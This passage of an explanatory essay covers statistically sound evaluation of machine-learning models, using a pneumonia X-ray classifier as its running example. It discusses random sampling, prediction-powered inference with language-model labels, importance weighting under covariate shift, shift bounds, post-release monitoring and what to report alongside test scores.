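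A random sample of 1,000 cases can estimate a model's error rate more accurately than a million convenient cases. In the earlier example of Meng's identity, the model was wrong on 10% of its population, but a million cases chosen with a slight bias toward easy ones gave 8.5%. A random sample of 1,000 has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, so in about 88% of draws its estimate would be closer to the true rate than 8.5% is. Its 95% confidence interval would also contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The interval from the million cases would miss the true rate because it would be centered on 8.5% and only a fraction of a point wide.

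Labelling takes the most time. At two minutes an image, a radiologist needs about 33 hours to label 1,000 images, or about 100 hours in total if three radiologists read each one. The hospital also needs a complete list to draw the sample from.

Missing labels can make an error estimate unreliable even when the sample is random. Suppose the radiologists can't agree on 100 of the 1,000 images, and the classifier misreads 70 of the other 900. Dropping the disputed images gives an error of 7.8%, but the error on the full sample could be anywhere from 7%, if the classifier got all the disputed images right, to 17%, if it got them all wrong. The hospital can report that range without assuming anything about the disputed images, but it would need more labels to narrow it.

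This is a bigger problem for surveys of people, since many don't answer. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India the large survey was off by 37 points on average and the designed one by 14, but a true random sample of 2,700 people would have a margin of error of only about 2 points.

Nor can a probability sample represent anything missing from the list, such as next year's patients and scanners.

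### Adding machine labels to a few human ones

Once the hospital has 1,000 labelled X-rays, it can use the other 99,000 to narrow the margin. A second model guesses each X-ray's label, which costs almost nothing. Write m for the guessed loss, which is 1 if the classifier disagrees with the second model and 0 if they agree. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines the two kinds of label:

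estimated error = average of m on the unlabelled cases + average of (ℓ − m) on the labelled cases

The second average corrects the second model's mistakes. If both sets are random samples of the same population, m has the same expected value in each, so those values cancel and leave the expected value of ℓ. This holds no matter how inaccurate the second model is, provided it didn't train on these cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

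Suppose the second model finds 6.0% errors among the unlabelled X-rays. Among the 1,000 labelled ones, radiologists find 101 errors. The second model catches 56 of those, misses 45, and wrongly reports another 6. The correction is (45 − 6)/1,000, or 3.9 points, so the estimate is 9.9%. Its margin is

1.96 × √(variance of (ℓ − m)/n + variance of m/N)

where n is the number of labelled cases and N the number of unlabelled ones. This gives 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 from the human labels alone. The machine labels are therefore worth about 800 extra human ones. Almost all the remaining margin comes from the first term, so the hospital would gain little from a million more machine labels.

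A weak second model can make the estimate worse. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer and agreed with them 68.34% of the time. If each side wins half the comparisons, the variance of a human label is 0.25 and the variance of the difference between human and machine labels is 0.317, so adding the machine labels at full weight would widen the margin of error.

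*PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the machine labels by a number λ in both averages. The machine labels still cancel on average, so the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. Setting λ to 0 leaves only the human labels, so in large samples the best λ never does worse than human labels alone. For the chatbot judge, the best λ is about 0.37, which lowers the variance by 13%, about as much as adding 16% more human labels would.

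Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, applied the method to product search at Amazon. On a public benchmark, Divekar estimated what share of the top four search results were relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding 60,000 queries judged by the language model Claude 3 Sonnet lowered it to 3.50, and 3,000 judged queries did nearly as well. A cheaper model, Claude 3 Haiku, gave a standard error of 3.86 at a twelfth of the cost.

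Divekar then ranked three versions of a working search system using 8,400 machine labels and 100 human labels, which took experts two hours. The language model's judgements alone were too generous and couldn't separate the versions. The corrected estimates ranked them in the same order as a live experiment that gave different versions to different customers. The best version raised daily sales by about 4%. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because three versions have only six possible orders and sales depend on more than the relevance of results.

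The method can't repair a biased choice of labelled cases. If radiologists label only the clear images, the correction reflects only the second model's mistakes on clear images. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) tested this on house prices and found that every method was biased when a price's chance of being missing depended on the price itself. It also found that intervals were too narrow when the same data were used both to train the prediction model and to correct it.

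Divekar warns that if queries change over time, a correction from old labels may not suit new queries. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of the method in AI evaluation also assume that earlier results didn't influence which cases people labelled. Newer versions relax this assumption for some problems.

### Reweighting the cases already at hand

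If the second hospital can't label anything, the developers can give more weight to their own test cases that resemble its patients. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces this approach to Shimodaira's 2000 paper on covariate shift, a change in the inputs but not in the relation between inputs and labels.

Write q(x) for the probability of input x in the collected data, p(x) for its probability in the target, and L(x) for the model's expected loss on that input. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

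target error = sum of p(x)L(x) = sum of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × L(x)

The last sum is an average over the collected data with weights w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The developers can therefore estimate the target error from their n test cases as

weighted test error = [w(x₁)ℓ₁ + … + w(xₙ)ℓₙ] / n

Suppose 10% of the first hospital's X-rays come from portable scanners, and the classifier misreads 6% of fixed-scanner images and 26% of portable-scanner images. Its test error is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 26% = 8%. At the second hospital, 20% of X-rays come from portable scanners, so portable-scanner images get a weight of 0.2/0.1 = 2 and fixed-scanner images get a weight of 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89. The weighted error is 10%.

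*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) describes the two assumptions the derivation needs. First, labels must depend on the inputs in the same way in the target and the collected data, so that the same L(x) applies to both. Second, every kind of case in the target must be possible in the collected data, because otherwise q(x) is zero and the weight is undefined.

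The first assumption fails if the hospitals label images differently, as those in the pneumonia study did. It also fails if the weights leave out a relevant difference between the hospitals. For example, if the second hospital's portable scanners are older and give blurrier images, weighting only by whether the scanner was portable doesn't account for the blur.

Even when both assumptions hold, uneven weights waste data. The effective sample size is

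(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

The table shows what happens to 10,000 test images as portable ones become rarer in the first hospital's archive, if they still make up 20% of the target.

| Portable images in the test | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9,000 |
| 100 | 20 | about 2,150 |
| 10 | 200 | about 250 |
| 0 | none exists | none |

According to *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018), there are usually many small weights and a few large ones, which skews the distribution of the estimate. Suppose only 3 in 10,000 archive images are portable, so each portable image has a weight of 667. The weighted error averages the true 10% over many test sets, but the developers have only one. In about 46% of test sets of 10,000 images, the classifier misreads no portable images and the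 weighted error is about 4.8%, less than half the true error. Each misread portable image adds 6.7 points.

Developers also have to estimate the weights, usually from unlabelled target images. One way is to train a classifier to predict which hospital an image came from, using equal numbers of images from each. If the predicted probability is four times as high for the second hospital as for the first, the image gets a weight of 4. The more easily the classifier can tell the hospitals apart, the more extreme the weights become.

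Maia Polo and Vicente prove that, in a large sample, adding a feature never raises the effective sample size. For example, if each of 20 independent features alone would reduce the effective sample size to 90% of the sample, all 20 together would reduce it to 12% (0.9 to the power 20). They therefore recommend reducing the number of features first. But if the developers drop a feature that affects the errors, the first assumption fails.

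A common compromise is to soften the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. With ten portable images, taking square roots raises the effective sample size from about 250 to about 8,200, but it also lowers the expected result to 6.3% when the true value is 10%. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on things the developers don't know, such as how severe the shift is. Softening is more useful for training a model, where some bias may be worth accepting for stability, than for reporting its error.

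Weighting cannot make up for cases that nobody collected. If a map has large areas without samples, de Bruin and colleagues advise collecting more samples or leaving those areas off the map.

### Stating how much shift to allow

A developer who can't measure the shift can still calculate how much a shift of a given size could raise the error. The table shows three ways to limit the shift, starting from an expected error of 8% on the collected data.

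| What the user assumes about the target | Highest possible error |
|---|---|
| At most 5% of cases are of a new kind, and the rest are distributed as in the collected data | 12.6% |
| No kind of case is more than twice as common as in the collected data | 16% |
| The weights have a standard deviation of at most 1/3 | 17% |

The first row gives the error if the model misreads every new case, which is 0.95 × 8% + 5%. Only this row of the three allows for cases nobody collected. In the second row, the error is highest if every kind of case the model misreads becomes twice as common.

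The third row follows from the weighted average. The weights average 1, so the difference between the target error and the collected error is the covariance of the weight and the loss. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, which here is 1/3 × 0.27, or 9 points. The scanner example has this spread of weights, but its error rises by only 2 points. The bound is much higher because it covers the case where the heavier weights fall on the images the classifier misreads.

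Meng's identity gives a similar bound if the user supplies a limit on the correlation between a case's selection and its loss.

Some bounds also cover sampling error, but they can be too wide to use. Maia Polo and Vicente adapt a bound on how far the target error can exceed the weighted test error, which holds for every model in a class at once. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective share of the sample. With 10,000 cases, an effective share of 90% and a fairly simple class (one with a pseudo-dimension of 5, a measure related to VC dimension), it is about 35 percentage points at 95% confidence. It also requires both assumptions of reweighting.

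The test data can't provide the 5%, the factor of two or the correlation, so the user has to supply them from knowledge of the hospitals. It may be easier to start with an acceptable error and work backwards. If the second hospital can accept an error of 12%, then by the calculation in the first row, up to 4.3% of its images can be of a new kind. The hospital's radiographers probably can't estimate the classifier's error, but they may well know whether more than one image in 23 comes from equipment or patients not found at the first hospital.

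### Testing after release

Only cases collected during use are certain to come from the target. The second hospital can first run the classifier on every new X-ray without showing doctors the results. Radiologists then label a random sample of these X-rays, so the hospital can estimate the classifier's error rate before any patient depends on it.

A silent run can't show what happens when doctors act on the predictions. To find out, the hospital can introduce the classifier in stages and randomly choose which patients' doctors see its output first. Relying on volunteers would work poorly, because they may have easier cases or check the output more carefully. Starting small also limits the harm. A language model that would cause 100 failures a day in full use would cause about one a day if it handled only 1% of those uses.

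After that, the hospital can keep drawing random samples, as the Indian eye-screening programme did every quarter. With 400 X-rays, a rise in the error rate from 8% to 16% would be obvious, but a rise to 10% would be within the margin of error. The hospital would need about 1,200 X-rays to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller rise.

Labels may arrive late. Suppose a confirmed diagnosis takes up to three months, and a software update on 1 January doubles the classifier's error rate from 8% to 16%. The last labels for the January to March sample arrive at the end of June. By then the hospital has taken about 50,000 X-rays, and the update has caused about 4,000 extra misreadings. A drift alarm on the images might go off sooner, but it can't measure the error rate.

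If the hospital calculates the error from only the labels that have arrived, the classifier could look too good, because obvious pneumonia may get a quick diagnosis while doubtful cases wait for more tests. The hospital should instead wait until every patient in the sample is due a result, or have radiologists read the sampled images within days. Using radiologists is faster, but it measures agreement with them rather than with the final diagnosis.

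New samples can also replace a test set that developers have used too often, and the old cases can then go into training. But if the old version of the classifier scored 8% on the old test set and a new version scores 9% on the new one, the difference may come from the classifier or from a change in the patients. Developers can separate the two effects by running both versions on both test sets before training on the old cases.

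Monitoring finds problems only after they have affected patients. It also misses people the classifier is never run on, such as patients whom doctors decide not to X-ray.

### What to report with a test score

Much of this depends on details that often aren't reported with published scores. Baygin and colleagues write that stating "10-fold cross-validation was used" isn't enough, because a reader also needs to know the independent unit, how developers chose the model, and how they handled missing data. Checklists don't always require such details. Dhar and colleagues identified 22 recurring concerns about evaluation in their review, many of which institutional checklists don't cover.

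LUCAS, a European land survey, is a probability sample, but de Bruin and colleagues note that its selection probabilities are unpublished, so outsiders can't calculate the right weights.

The table sets out what a report should state, with the X-ray classifier as an example.

| Subject | What to state | For the X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Which cases, places and dates the score describes, and which the developers claim it applies to | Describes one hospital's archive; no evidence yet for other hospitals |
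| Sampling | How cases entered the test, their selection chances if known, and how many the developers excluded or couldn't label | Convenience sample with unknown chances; number of X-rays dropped for lack of consent or a clear report |
| Clustering | The independent unit, the number of units and of cases, and how the margin of error allows for clustering | 10,000 X-rays from 500 patients; 8% ± 1.7 points if losses within a patient have a correlation of 0.5 |
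| Split | What the developers held out, what training and test data still share, and how often they used the test set | Whole patients held out; same scanners and hospital; one final test |

Developers can make the score more useful by also publishing the result for each test case, with its scanner, ward and patient group where privacy allows. The second hospital could then reweight the cases to match its own mix of patients, recalculate the 8%, and see which of its patients have no counterpart in the test.
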